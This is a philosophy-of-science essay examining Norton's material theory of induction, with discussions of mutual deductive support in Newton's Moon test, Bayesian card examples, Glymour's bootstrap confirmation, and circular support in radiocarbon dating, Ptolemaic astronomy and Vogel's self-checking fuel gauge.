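According to Norton, Scholl is uncomfortable with the idea that purely deductive inferences can turn into an induction, all the more so because, in the planetary example, A seems to hold if and only if B does. Norton takes Scholl's worry to be that this deductive relation might be all there is, leaving no place for induction.

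Norton admits that such examples troubled him too when he first found them. But he kept finding more, and he saw no way to dismiss them as mistakes.

He replies that the "if and only if" is only a statement of deductive logic and yields no facts about the planets until we add evidence. Astronomers provide that evidence when they find that ellipses fit the observed positions closely enough, and the combined inference from the positions to "A and B" is inductive. He adds in a footnote that the equivalence isn't quite correct, since an inverse-square law also permits parabolas and hyperbolas.

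This reply does show where induction enters the planetary example. A finite number of imperfectly measured positions cannot guarantee that a planet follows an ellipse at all other times, so an astronomer who fits an ellipse to them takes an ordinary inductive step from E to A. B then follows from A by Newton's theorem. But on this account the structure is inductive because it contains an inductive step, which is much less surprising than the claim that deductive steps can combine to form an induction.

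The reply also doesn't transfer easily to the Moon test. The connection between ellipses and the inverse-square law is mainly mathematical, so the observed positions add new information. In the Moon test, the equivalence of A and B already depends on the measured accelerations, so adding the same measurements again still leaves us with only "A if and only if B".

Norton's second point is that each hypothesis in an arch also has support from outside it. He cites Kepler's careful study of the planets' motions as support for the ellipses, and Kepler's harmonic law as support for the inverse-square law. Under the harmonic law, the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun.

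The harmonic law does provide a separate argument for B. For a circular orbit, the acceleration towards the Sun is proportional to the distance divided by the square of the period. Under the harmonic law, the square of the period is proportional to the cube of the distance, so the acceleration is inversely proportional to the square of the distance. Jupiter, for example, is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 11.86 years to orbit it. Its acceleration is 5.2/11.86², or about 0.037, times the Earth's, and 1/5.2² is also about 0.037. This argument uses a comparison between planets at different distances, whereas the argument from ellipses uses each planet's motion around its own orbit.

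Kepler's study of the planets' motions is less clearly separate, because the observed positions of the planets are already the evidence E. Still, one independent reason is enough. Any reason to believe B is a reason to reject "neither A nor B", and once that is rejected, A follows as well. The benefit of the mutual deductions is that evidence for either hypothesis counts for both, though the evidence has to come from outside the pair.

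Finally, Norton repeats his claim that an arch is safer with deductive sides than with inductive ones. The claim has some force, because inductive sides allow A to be true and B false, or the reverse, and deductive sides exclude both possibilities. But the argument won't persuade someone who doubts that an arch of either kind can support its conclusion. In the book, Norton grants that inductive risk also arises "in the combined structure", and making the sides deductive does not remove that risk.

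The reply therefore shows that it is consistent to say that E together with either hypothesis entails the other, while E alone supports both only inductively. It does not show that the mutual deductions produce the inductive support. Norton's historical examples can't show this either because, as he says, the hypotheses in them have other evidence in their favour. We can't tell from these examples how confident anyone should have been in the pair without that evidence.

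Julien Tricard, who reviewed the book for another journal, had raised a related objection. As Norton reports it, Tricard holds that a proposition can support another only if its own support is already secure. Norton answered that his book contains many harmless cases of mutual support, presumably including radiocarbon dating. In his précis, he concedes that a circle of support can leave its propositions underdetermined, meaning that the evidence does not settle which to accept. He recommends looking for more evidence when this happens. "A if and only if B" leaves such a choice open, because it is true if A and B are both true and also if both are false.

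Norton's own theory also requires a warranting fact for every inductive inference, and the inference from E to "A and B" is inductive. His summary of the Moon test gives a warranting fact for each deduction but none for this inductive inference.

We can suggest one for him. Perhaps, if a force follows an inverse-square law wherever astronomers can check, it generally also follows that law closer to the attracting body. Newton's results for Jupiter's moons, the planets and our Moon would be evidence for this. Given such a fact, we could infer B by a nearly deductive step and then deduce A from B and the measured accelerations. We would not need to deduce B from A, and the argument would be close to the one Newton published.

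## Whether mutual derivation raises confidence

In Norton's pattern, the evidence implies that A and B are either both true or both false. We need probabilities to work out how much the evidence should raise our confidence that both are true. We can start with a card game, because shuffling and dice make its probabilities a matter of fact.

### Two cards and a bell

Suppose the conjurer has two packs of ten cards, each with three red and seven black. He shuffles them, draws one card from each and looks at both in private. If both cards are red, he rings a bell. If their colours differ, he stays silent. If both are black, he rolls a die and rings the bell with a probability x announced in advance.

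Let A be the claim that the left card is red, B the claim that the right card is red, and E the fact that the bell rings. As with the sealed envelopes, A follows from B and E, and B follows from A and E, so both of Norton's deductions are valid whatever x is.

Over 10,000 rounds with x = 0.05, both cards are red about 900 times (0.3 × 0.3 of the total), the colours differ 4,200 times, and both cards are black 4,900 times. The bell rings whenever both cards are red, and also in about 245 of the rounds with two black cards. So it rings about 1,145 times, and both cards are red in 900 of those cases, or 79 per cent.

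This is an application of Bayes' rule, a theorem that gives the probability of a hypothesis in the light of some evidence. We take the probability that the hypothesis and the evidence are both true and divide it by the total probability of the evidence. Here that gives

P(A and B | E) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49x),

where the left-hand side means "the probability of A and B, given E". Three values of x give very different results:

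| Chance of a ring if both cards are black (x) | Both cards red (0.09 before the bell) | Left card red (0.30 before the bell) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The last two columns agree because the bell rules out mixed colours. For x = 0.9 and x = 1, the bell makes it more probable that both cards are red but less probable that the left card is. Before the bell, the left card had a 0.30 probability of being red, and 0.21 of that came from rounds in which the right card was black. The bell excludes those rounds. So it can be correct to say that E supports "A and B" even though anyone who hears the bell should believe A less than before.

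To find out when each claim gains, we can compare how often the bell rings if the left card is red and if it is black. If it is red, the bell rings only when the right card is red too, which has probability 0.3. If it is black, the right card must also be black and the die must come up, which has probability 0.7x. The bell raises the probability of a red left card only if 0.3 is greater than 0.7x, so x must be below about 0.43. If both claims start with the same probability p, the general condition is

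x < p / (1 − p).

For p above one half, the condition holds even if x is 1. If six cards in each pack were red and we learned from the bell only that the colours matched, each card's chance of being red would rise from 0.60 to 0.69. Learning that two claims are either both true or both false can therefore raise confidence in both without other evidence, but only if they were already more likely than not. If both were unlikely, it lowers confidence in them.

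The pair became more probable in all three cases because the bell always rings for two red cards. Norton's pattern doesn't require that. Suppose the conjurer rings for two red cards only one time in ten, and always for two black ones. Both deductions remain valid, but hearing the bell now lowers the probability that both cards are red from 0.09 to about 0.02. The deductions alone therefore don't determine whether the evidence raises or lowers the pair's probability.

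Whether mutual derivation raises confidence depends on how much more probable the evidence E is if claims A and B are both true than if both are false. If A and B together entail E, then E is certain when both are true, so the comparison depends only on how probable E would be if both were false.

### How surprising the Moon test was

In the Moon test, we can treat the Moon's measured motion as known and let E be the fact that stones fall about 15 Paris feet in their first second. A single inverse-square force would make them fall that far. Then x is the probability that they would fall that far if gravity didn't hold the Moon in its orbit and the force that did hold it departed from the inverse-square law between the Moon and the Earth's surface.

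In the world with a 1/r force and a separate terrestrial one, E is certain, but only because we chose the terrestrial force to make up the difference. The value of x is an average over all the ways in which both hypotheses could be false, weighted by plausibility. In most of them, stones would fall some other distance. Suppose, for illustration, that every distance up to 100 Paris feet was equally likely and that the measurements agree to within half a foot. Then x is 0.01, and if each hypothesis started with a probability of 0.3, the probability that both are true rises to 0.95.

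Newton knew how far stones fall long before he published the test, so x can't be the degree to which he expected the result. The philosopher of science Clark Glymour based a well-known objection to Bayesian accounts on such "old evidence". The usual reply is to ask how probable the result would have been for someone who knew the Moon's motion but had never timed a falling stone. That question is reasonable, but the probability can't be looked up.

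The planetary example looks weaker if we read its hypotheses strictly, because "neither A nor B" then includes very nearly elliptical orbits under a very nearly inverse-square force. Positions measured in the seventeenth century were about as probable on that alternative as on the exact hypotheses, so they could hardly favour exact ellipses over nearly exact ones. They could still be strong evidence against orbits that differ a lot from ellipses.

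### Glymour's bootstrap confirmation

In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), Glymour wanted to explain, without relying on probabilities, how one part of a theory can help to test another. He called his account *bootstrap confirmation*. A scientist uses parts of a theory to calculate, from observations, the quantities that a hypothesis is about, and checks whether they fit the hypothesis. It must also be true that some other possible observations, put through the same calculation, would have contradicted the hypothesis.

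Hubble's law is a simple case. It states that galaxies recede from us at speeds proportional to their distances, so speed divided by distance should be the same for all of them. In data that Edwin Hubble and Milton Humason published in 1931, the Virgo cluster was 1.82 megaparsecs away (a megaparsec is about 3.26 million light years) and receding at 890 kilometres per second, a ratio of 489. The Leo cluster was twenty times as far away, and its ratio was 540. Eight of the ten groups of galaxies in the data had ratios between 477 and 540, and the other two had ratios of 669 and 710.

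The astronomers used part of the law to define the ratio, but the ratios could still have disagreed. If the astronomers had measured only the distances and calculated the speeds from the law, the ratios would have agreed perfectly whether or not the law was true.

The Moon test meets Glymour's conditions in both directions, because we can use either hypothesis to test the other, and a different acceleration of falling stones would have counted against the hypothesis being tested. Glymour reconstructs Newton's whole argument for universal gravitation along these lines in his book.

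But the card game meets the same conditions. If we assume that the right card is red, we can infer from the bell that the left card is red, and we could have inferred from silence that it was black. This holds even for x = 0.9, when the bell makes each card less likely to be red. Glymour's verdict isn't exactly wrong, because bootstrap confirmation is always relative to a theory, and the bell is excellent evidence for A for someone who already accepts B. But the verdict doesn't help us decide what to think if B is as doubtful as A.

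Douven and Meijs (2006), in *Bootstrap confirmation made quantitative*, point out that Glymour's account is purely qualitative, since it covers whether evidence confirms a theory but not to what degree. They extend it to degrees of confirmation and ask separately how bootstrap confirmation relates to justification.

### Black ravens and eternal life

Glymour's main aim was to explain which parts of a theory a successful observation supports. His chief example was Kepler's laws. Three observations of a planet can fix its orbit, and a fourth then tests Kepler's first two laws, which describe how a single planet moves. The third, or harmonic, law compares planets with each other, so observations of just one planet shouldn't test it.

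Christensen (1983), in *Glymour on Evidential Relevance*, showed that Glymour's conditions have absurd results, such as allowing a black raven to confirm that everything is divine. Take a theory that consists of two unrelated claims: all ravens are black, and everything is divine. The theory entails that every object satisfies the condition "if it is a raven, it is black" and that every object is divine, so it also entails that an object satisfies the condition if and only if it is divine. A black raven satisfies the condition, so we can use the theory to infer that the raven is divine, which gives an instance of the hypothesis that everything is divine. A white raven would have failed the condition and given a counterinstance, so the evidence could have counted against the hypothesis.

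Christensen used a similar trick to test Kepler's third law by observing one planet. A theory that contains all three of Kepler's laws entails that if Mars obeys the first two, Venus has the same ratio of squared period to cubed distance as Mars. It also entails that if Mars *disobeys* them, the ratio for Venus is twice as large, because the theory rules out the "if" part. An astronomer observing only Mars can therefore confirm or refute a law about both planets.

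In *Revisions of Bootstrap Testing* (1983), Glymour conceded that his formal definition was untenable, but he thought one extra restriction would repair it. Roughly, the claims used in the calculation must constrain the quantities in the hypothesis independently of what the hypothesis implies about them. This stops a black raven from counting as evidence for pantheism. If everything is divine, the linking claim reduces to "all ravens are black", so it constrains divinity only through the pantheism it is supposed to test. Glymour accepted that his restriction would also exclude some good tests, because he preferred a theory of confirmation that was too strict to one that was too permissive.

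Christensen (1990), in *The Irrelevance of Bootstrapping*, argued that the revised theory was both. Suppose a man believes that all and only Zoroastrians will have eternal life, that anyone who wears a sudra, a religious garment, is a Zoroastrian, and that all and only Zoroastrians pray to Ahura Mazda. He sees his neighbour praying to Ahura Mazda in a sudra. He infers from the garment that the neighbour is a Zoroastrian, and from the prayer, together with his theory, that the neighbour will live for ever. Under the revised conditions, this confirms his belief about eternal life. But another man, who thinks that Zoroastrians are the only people who *won't* have eternal life, can claim the same support from the same observations.

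Żytkow, in *What Revisions Does Bootstrap Testing Need?* (1986), and John Earman and Glymour, in 1988, proposed other restrictions, but Christensen argues that neither proposal excludes cases like this one. *Toward A Defensible Bootstrapping* (1995) defends a further condition, based on Glymour's remarks about the variety of evidence, to avoid the counterexamples without turning bootstrapping into Bayesianism. Glymour also reported that the original difficulty disappears in relevance logic, which is stricter than standard logic. Christensen replies that relevance logic may rescue the hypothetico-deductive method just as well, in which case bootstrapping would lose its main advantage.

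His deeper objection is that no condition on logical structure alone can separate good tests from bad ones. Suppose a researcher believes that all AIDS patients carry a certain virus, and that a patient has a certain antibody if and only if the patient carries the virus. When she finds the antibody in patients, she rightly counts it as evidence for the virus. A colleague believes that all patients carry the virus and that all have the antibody, but he knows of no connection between the two, so for him the antibody is no evidence for the virus. Yet the two theories are logically equivalent, because each entails every claim in the other.

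Of the two researchers, only she would be surprised to find the antibody if the virus claim were false. In the card game, x = 0.05 and x = 0.9 differ in the same way. Probabilities also give the right answer in the Zoroastrian case, since a neighbour in a sudra is just as likely to pray to Ahura Mazda whichever of the two men is right about the afterlife. Christensen mentions probabilities as one way to supply what logic leaves out, but adds that the more we have to specify by hand, the less is left for a theory of confirmation to do.

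### Norton's objection to the numbers

Norton would not accept this use of probability without further argument. In *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference*, he grants that Bayesian analysis can be extraordinarily powerful, but only in domains where facts provide a basis for the probabilities. He thinks that elsewhere it produces meaningless numbers that can badly mislead us. In his 2024 book, he therefore rejects the suggestion that the large-scale structure of science needs a universal calculus of induction to hold it together.

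Norton illustrates the danger with what he calls the inductive disjunctive fallacy. Suppose there are very many possible outcomes and we have no evidence about any of them. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, each outcome gets a tiny probability. We then conclude that any particular outcome almost certainly won't occur, even though we started with no evidence. According to Norton, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen reasoned this way about why there is anything at all. Only one possible world is empty and very many are not, so van Inwagen concluded that an empty world is "as improbable as anything can be".

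The same objection applies to the illustrative figure for the Moon test. There, x was 0.01 because the possible falls were spread evenly over 100 Paris feet. With a range of 20 feet, x would have been 0.05 and the pair would have reached only 0.79. With a range of 1,000 feet, the pair would have exceeded 0.99. Nothing Newton knew about forces justifies choosing one of these ranges over the others, and a coincidence can look astonishing just because someone imagined many alternatives.

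A Bayesian can answer that the starting probabilities are personal opinions, which evidence will gradually correct. Norton replies that nothing in the calculation shows when an opinion has become a measure of support. A Bayesian can also use a set of probability assignments instead of one. Norton objects that this abandons the central Bayesian idea that support behaves like a single additive quantity. Using a set also gives little guidance here, because if it contains every value of x from 0 to 1, the final probability of the pair of hypotheses can be anywhere between 0.16 and 1.

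Norton gives a physical example in which the facts supply no probabilities. A point mass rests on top of a perfectly smooth dome of a particular shape. Newton's equations allow it to stay there forever or to start sliding at any time and in any direction, and they don't make any of these outcomes more probable than the others.

The philosopher Richard Dawid has used this example to argue against him. According to *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, Dawid asks what we should think if repeated trials always gave the same result. In the paper's version, the mass starts to slide after exactly 16.8 seconds in each of 20,000 trials. Surely we should expect 16.8 seconds the next time, although no known fact justifies the inference.

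Norton answers that the results may lead us to doubt that the theory is complete, in which case some new physics will provide the warrant. If we remain certain that it is complete, we have no more reason to expect a repetition than a gambler at a fair roulette wheel has after a long run of black. The paper defends Norton's theory overall but finds a weakness in the first answer, because the trials don't count against the original theory, which never implied that a regular pattern was unlikely.

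The same applies to x. Agreement between two measurements counts against "neither A nor B" only if something makes that agreement unlikely when A and B are both false. If we have no background knowledge about that case, we have no basis for calling the agreement surprising.

### What survives without exact numbers

The card game shows that the same pair of deductions is compatible with strong support, weak support or a loss of support. This result doesn't depend on doubtful probabilities. Norton accepts facts about shuffled packs and fair dice as a basis for probabilities, so he should accept the game.

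Positive judgements need more information, but rough limits are sometimes enough. Suppose we know only that A and B were independent, that they started with the same probability, somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, and that x is at most 0.1. Then both hypotheses become more probable, because even a hypothesis that starts at 0.1 gains if x is below about 0.11. The size of the gain is still very uncertain. If x is 0.1, the final probability of each could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.91, depending on where they started.

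Norton also judges the strength of inferences without numbers. In 1897 J. J. Thomson found that electric and magnetic fields deflect cathode rays just as they would deflect charged particles. Thirty years later, Clinton Davisson and Lester Germer scattered the rays off a nickel crystal and obtained the kind of pattern that waves produce. Norton regards both inferences as strong, although one led to particles and the other to waves. He bases this judgement on specific facts about how particles and waves behave. These facts serve the same purpose as a low x, because they explain why a physicist would not expect such results from anything else.

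For the Moon test, a suitable fact might be that unrelated forces generally don't match in strength at the same place. A magnet may pull a nail with more or less force than the nail's weight, and making the two equal would take careful adjustment. If this holds for forces in general, the agreement between the stone and the Moon would have been unlikely without a common cause, and we can say so without putting a number on it. The argument then relies on a claim about what is generally true of unrelated forces, and that claim needs its own evidence.

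## When circular support is harmless and when it is empty

Anyone who keeps asking what supports each warranting fact in a science will eventually come back to a claim they have already used. Norton accepts that such circles are unavoidable, but he denies that they are automatically a fault. He thinks a critic has to show that a circle does harm, either by leading to a contradiction or by leaving open which claims are true.

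Contradictions are common in young theories. In 1917 Einstein based the first relativistic cosmology on the assumption that the universe is static. Hubble's discovery that the galaxies are receding contradicted the assumption, and Einstein dropped it. Norton compares this to finding an error in a budget because someone mistyped a receipt, which is a reason to correct the entry but not to give up on budgets.

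The circular support in John Dalton's atomic theory of 1808 was empty. Dalton needed the relative weights of oxygen and hydrogen atoms to work out the formula of water, and he needed the formula to work out the relative weights. He chose the formula HO. By modern measurements, water contains about eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen, so an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom if the formula is HO, 16 times as much if it is H₂O, and 4 times as much if it is HO₂. Each formula gives weights that lead back to the same formula, so checking the formula against the weights could never have produced a contradiction.

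Norton's remedy is to look for further evidence. In Dalton's case, finding it took more than half a century. Chemists used evidence from outside the circle, such as the fact that two litres of hydrogen combine with one litre of oxygen, and that equal volumes of gas under the same conditions contain equal numbers of molecules.

Sometimes no further evidence is available. We may never learn some details of an ancient civilisation because the remains have perished. If no possible observation could decide a question, Norton suspects that we are free to settle it by convention. Einstein thought that synchronising clocks in different places involved such a convention. To synchronise them with light signals, we need to know how fast light travels in one direction, and to measure that speed, we need synchronised clocks. Philosophers still dispute whether he was right.

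Many circles are harmless. Norton's simplest example is the yin-yang symbol, in which the black area B equals the white area W, and W equals the total area, 1, minus B. Each quantity depends on the other, yet both must be ½. The equations B = W and W = B also form a circle, but they fit any value because the second repeats the first.

Norton also considers the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which has no sum in the ordinary sense. If we assume it has a sum S, then S = 1 − S, so S = ½. He points out that ½ is correct under a broader definition of "sum". But under the ordinary definition, the example shows that circular reasoning can give a unique value for a quantity that doesn't exist.

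### Inductive debt

Norton insists that scientists keep track of their inductive debts. If they can't find independent support for a supposition, he says, they must judge the inference that relied on it to be unwarranted, however plausible it looked.

Radiocarbon dating began with an assumption that still needed support. Plants take in carbon from the air, and about one in a trillion of those carbon atoms is the radioactive form, carbon-14. After a plant dies, half of its remaining carbon-14 decays every 5,730 years. In the 1940s the chemist Willard Libby realised that he could calculate the age of a piece of wood or linen from the carbon-14 left in it, provided he knew how much it had contained at the start. The natural assumption was that it had contained as much as a living plant does today.

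The dates are sensitive to this supposition. If a plant started with 10 per cent more carbon-14 than today's plants, the calculation will date it about 790 years too young. Norton recounts that by the 1960s researchers had found clear discrepancies between radiocarbon dates and the known ages of objects. The level of carbon-14 in the air had varied over the centuries, and nobody could calculate the variation from theory.

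Researchers therefore measured the carbon-14 in samples of known age and drew a calibration curve to convert radiocarbon ages into calendar ages. The correction can reach 20 per cent. They began with tree rings and later added other archives, as Reimer describes in *Evolution of Radiocarbon Calibration*. They also kept measuring carbon-14 in the environment, an approach that *Radiocarbon calibration from bane to blessing* traces back to the earliest papers on the method.

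The researchers never found support for their original supposition that atmospheric carbon-14 levels were constant, because it was false. They replaced it with a calibration curve and found support for that. Norton (2020), in *Circularity*, concludes that cross-checks between historical and radiocarbon dating have eliminated the original uncertainties.

Norton (2018), in *The Use of Hypotheses in Determining Distances in Our Planetary System*, gives Ptolemy's scheme for the distances of the planets as an example of a hypothesis that never received the independent support it needed. Surveyors can measure the distance to a mountain they cannot reach, but the planets were too far away for ancient astronomers to do the same with their instruments. Ptolemy, who worked in the second century and put the Earth at the centre, could calculate only the ratio of each planet's greatest distance to its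 smallest. The ratio was 88 to 34 for Mercury and 104 to 16 for Venus.

To get actual distances, he supposed that each planet moves inside its own thick spherical shell, and that the shells fit together without gaps. Then the greatest distance of one body is the smallest distance of the next:

1. Ptolemy put the Moon's greatest distance at 64 times the Earth's radius, so this was also Mercury's smallest distance.
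2. Mercury's greatest distance was then 64 × 88/34, or about 166 Earth radii.
3. Venus started at 166, so its greatest distance was 166 × 104/16, or about 1,079.

Continuing outwards from the Sun, Ptolemy put Saturn's greatest distance at 19,865 Earth radii. He packed the shells together because "it is not conceivable that there be in Nature a vacuum" (Bernard Goldstein's translation, reproduced in *From Kepler to Ptolemy 15*, 2025). He added more cautiously that if there are gaps, the distances can be no smaller than his figures.

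Ptolemy did have something that looked like independent support. From eclipses he had calculated the Sun's smallest distance as 1,160 Earth radii, only about 7 per cent beyond the outer edge of Venus's shell. The two calculations could easily have disagreed by a factor of ten. But small errors in the eclipse method produce very large errors in the distance, and the Sun is really about 23,500 Earth radii away, farther than Ptolemy placed Saturn. One surprising match can mislead, and it took much better measurements to show that this one was a coincidence.

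Copernicus also relied on a supposition, that the planets circle the Sun. If they do, their distances follow from observed angles. For example, Venus never appears more than about 46° from the Sun, so its distance from the Sun must be about sin 46°, or 0.72, times ours. Later work, above all Newton's mechanics, gave this supposition the independent support that Ptolemy's spheres never got.

Norton thinks this outcome is typical because, when two systems compete, an advantage tends to grow until one has eliminated the other. New evidence for one system gives it more facts that can warrant further inferences and leaves its rival with fewer.

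This is plausible as long as people keep collecting evidence, but a self-reinforcing advantage could also start from a misleading result. Norton allows that a weakened system may recover when new evidence turns up. It took some fourteen centuries for that to happen with Ptolemy's astronomy, which would have looked to most astronomers in that time like a mature science without a serious competitor.

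### Loops of probabilities

Some philosophers think that a circle of claims can have a definite probability without any foundation outside it. David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg work out the mathematics in *Fading Foundations* (2017), a book on chains and loops of probabilistic support. The simplest loop has two claims, A and B, each of which supports the other. Suppose that

- P(A|B) = P(B|A) = α, the probability of either claim if the other is true, and
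- P(A|not B) = P(B|not A) = β, the probability of either claim if the other is false.

A is true either together with B or without it, so its total probability is

P(A) = αP(B) + β(1 − P(B)).

The same equation holds with A and B exchanged. If each claim supports the other, α is greater than β, and the two equations can hold together only if P(A) = P(B). Substituting P(A) for P(B) gives

P(A) = β / (1 − α + β).

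Nothing in this formula refers to evidence outside the loop. With α = 0.99, so that each claim almost guarantees the other, it gives these results:

| Probability of one claim if the other is false (β) | Probability of each claim |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 |

A small change in β therefore takes the claims from very doubtful to very probable. To see why, imagine two towns, each with 11,000 pairs of semi-detached houses. In the first town, both houses have solar panels in 990 pairs, neither has them in 9,990, and only one has them in the other 20. In the second town, both have them in 9,900 pairs, neither in 900, and only one in 200. (In the mixed pairs, the left and the right house have them equally often.)

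In both towns, a house whose neighbour has panels has a 99 per cent chance of having them too. But one house in eleven has panels in the first town, and ten in eleven have them in the second. To tell which town they are in, someone who knows the 99 per cent figure also needs to know how often a house has panels when its neighbour doesn't, which is once in a thousand in the first town and once in ten in the second.

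Rewriting the formula in terms of odds shows the same thing. The odds on A, P(A)/P(not A), are β/(1 − α), so they depend on the ratio between β and 1 − α, which correspond to the two ways that one claim can be true while the other is false.

When both derivations are exact, α is 1 and β is 0, and the ratio is 0/0. Both equations then reduce to P(A) = P(B), which doesn't determine the value of either probability. Similarly, in a town where every pair of houses matches, any proportion of the houses may have panels. Treating both derivations as exact while leaving β slightly above 0 as a precaution would be a mistake. The formula then gives P(A) = 1, but the assumptions conflict unless both claims are already certain.

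Nearly deductive loops avoid the 0/0, but they are hardly more useful in practice. In the Moon test, 1 − α would be the probability that some other force holds the Moon although the inverse-square law is true, and β would be the probability that gravity holds it although the law is false. Given the measured accelerations, both are close to zero, and they differ from zero only because of errors in the measurements and background assumptions. Nobody could estimate the ratio of two such numbers with any confidence. Norton's objection to probabilities without a factual basis also applies here, since the formula takes α and β as given.

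Tight loops pass on outside evidence with little loss. Suppose α = 0.99 and β = 0.01, so that each claim starts at 0.50, and a new observation raises B to 0.90 and bears on A only through B. By the first equation, A rises to 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.90, or about 0.89.

### Agreement between independent sources

A defender of circular support may reply that agreement among a large body of claims is itself evidence that they are true. C. I. Lewis gave the classic version of this idea in 1946. If several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, we can become highly confident in it, because they would be unlikely to hit on the same falsehood. Lewis thought each witness needed at least a little initial credibility. Laurence BonJour argued in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) that enough agreement could make up for having none.

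Michael Huemer showed in 1997, and Erik Olsson argued at length in *Against Coherence* (2005), that Lewis was right if the witnesses really are independent. The reason is easy to see in an example. A crime has ten equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit with probability r. Otherwise the witness picks one of the nine innocent suspects at random. If two witnesses both name Smith, Bayes' rule gives

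P(Smith is guilty) = r² / (r² + (1 − r)²/9).

Witnesses who are right 30 per cent of the time are unreliable but better than guessing. One of them raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.10 to 0.30. Two who agree raise it to 0.62, and three to 0.86.

Witnesses who guess have r = 0.10. If two of them name Smith, the probability that they are right is, by the formula, 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09), which is still 0.10. It would stay at 0.10 if a hundred guessers all named Smith. In reality we would start to suspect that they knew something, but then we would no longer be assuming that they guess. If witnesses are right less often than guessers, their agreement counts in Smith's favour.

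The result depends on the independence condition, which says that once we fix who is guilty, one witness's statement makes no difference to what another says. In 2007 Huemer pointed out that a defender of BonJour's position can reject this condition. Suppose a general sends two messengers to report on a bridge. He tells them to say the same word, "oak" or "elm", if the bridge is safe, and different words if it isn't, and he tosses a coin to decide who says what. Hearing "oak" from one messenger is no evidence about the bridge, since it is equally likely either way, but if both say "oak", the bridge must be safe.

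So sources with no credibility of their own can be informative together, but only if the listener knows about the arrangement. That knowledge warrants the inference, and it comes from outside the two messages. Without it, two reports of "oak" are no more informative than one of "oak" and one of "elm".

Agreement between witnesses is informative because they report separately and could have disagreed. The hypotheses in Norton's pairs are derived from each other, and once the evidence makes them equivalent, they can't disagree. Calling them "mutually supporting" makes it easy to confuse them with separate reports.

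### A gauge that checks itself

Jonathan Vogel described a purer case of empty agreement in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000). A driver, Roxanne, trusts her fuel gauge although she has never checked it. One day the gauge reads "full", and she reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full. (She believes this because of the gauge.)
3. So the gauge is right this time.

She does the same on many other days, finds that the gauge has been right every time, and concludes that it is reliable.

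Roxanne has learned nothing about the gauge, because she would have counted the same unbroken run of successes if it were stuck on "full". Vogel was arguing against reliabilism, the theory that a belief amounts to knowledge if a reliable process produced it. If the gauge happens to be reliable, each of her steps seems acceptable under that theory: she sees the dial correctly, gets her belief about the tank from a reliable instrument, combines the two and generalises from many cases.

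Norton's theory requires warranting facts to be true, but doesn't require anyone to know them. If the gauge is in fact reliable, that fact warrants the inference from the dial to the tank, so the example looks troublesome for Norton too. But his rule about debts prevents Roxanne from going on to conclude that the gauge is reliable. She supposed its reliability, so she needs independent support for it, which the gauge's own readings cannot provide. In Norton's classification, her circle is harmful because the readings fit a good gauge and a stuck one equally well, and so leave the question open. He adds that such a circle causes trouble only if someone pretends that it settles the matter, as Roxanne does.

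Roxanne's gauge and radiocarbon dating both involve a circle, but only the radiocarbon dates could have conflicted with what they were checked against. Roxanne copied her belief about the tank from the gauge, so no reading could have conflicted with it. Historical dates come from inscriptions, styles and tree rings, and they did conflict with the first radiocarbon dates. Roxanne could get a comparable check by filling an empty tank with a known number of litres or by driving until the engine stops.

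Calibration brings back a little of Roxanne's problem. Norton writes that researchers adjusted the two sets of dates to each other exactly as needed to remove the contradictions, and could then use each set to check the other. But if they drew the curve to fit certain samples, it agrees with those samples at least partly because they drew it that way. A correct date for a beam used to draw the curve would therefore be only weak evidence that the curve is accurate.

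Norton mentions an acacia beam from the tomb of Zoser at Sakkara, which archaeologists had dated to 4,650 years ago, give or take 75. To avoid circularity, researchers can leave the beam out, redraw the radiocarbon curve from the remaining samples and then date the beam. Thousands of tree rings would still support almost the same curve, so the beam's radiocarbon date could provide a real check. Roxanne can't check her gauge this way, because without its readings she has no information about the tank.

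This also makes the radiocarbon circle less circular than it looks. Historical dates support radiocarbon dates, which support historical dates, but these may be dates of different objects. For example, tree rings support the calibration curve, and the curve supports the date of a mummy's wrapping. The circle appears when we treat all historical dates as one set and all radiocarbon dates as another.

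Norton's detailed example is the shroud of Turin, the linen cloth that some people believe to be the burial shroud of Jesus. In 1989 three laboratories reported with 95 per cent confidence that its flax had grown between 1260 and 1390. They had also dated three control samples, including one from the cope of St Louis d'Anjou, which historical and stylistic evidence places between 1290 and 1310. According to Norton, the laboratories' results agreed with the other evidence for all three controls, so either can be used to support the other. Here the dates could have disagreed, although the laboratories' attempt to hide which sample was which had failed.

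One control, linen from the mummy of a woman named Cleopatra, matches its historical date less closely than Norton suggests. An earlier radiocarbon test had dated the linen to between 110 BC and 75 AD. Norton compares this range with the reign of the emperor Trajan, to which a historical source assigns her, and gives the dates of that reign as 53 to 98 AD. But Trajan was born in 53 and reigned from 98 to 117, so the two ranges are at least 23 years apart. This isn't a contradiction, because the radiocarbon range has only 68 per cent confidence, so about one such range in three should miss the true date, and the linen may have been older than the burial. Still, Roxanne could never have found a mismatch like this.

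### Whether the regress returns as a circle

Worrall and Kelly, whom Norton quotes at length, objected to the material theory because warrants have to start somewhere. Kelly asks us to imagine the moment just before we acquired our first inductive knowledge, when we knew only particular observations and what follows from them deductively. To infer anything more, we would have needed a warranting fact among those observations, and none would have been general enough. Norton had suggested in 2003 that the regress of warrants might end in "brute facts of experience". Worrall replied that such facts would have to be about particular things, so the first step to a general claim would still have no warrant.

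Norton answers that we take the first step before we have support for it, as an inductive debt to be discharged later. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn argued in 2020 that discharging such debts will require an endless series of ever more general warrants. Norton replies that this assumes the tower of warrants he rejects. The support for the conservation of energy, for example, comes from James Joule's measurements of the heat that mechanical work produces, and from similar results for steam engines, batteries and chemical reactions, rather than from a more general principle.

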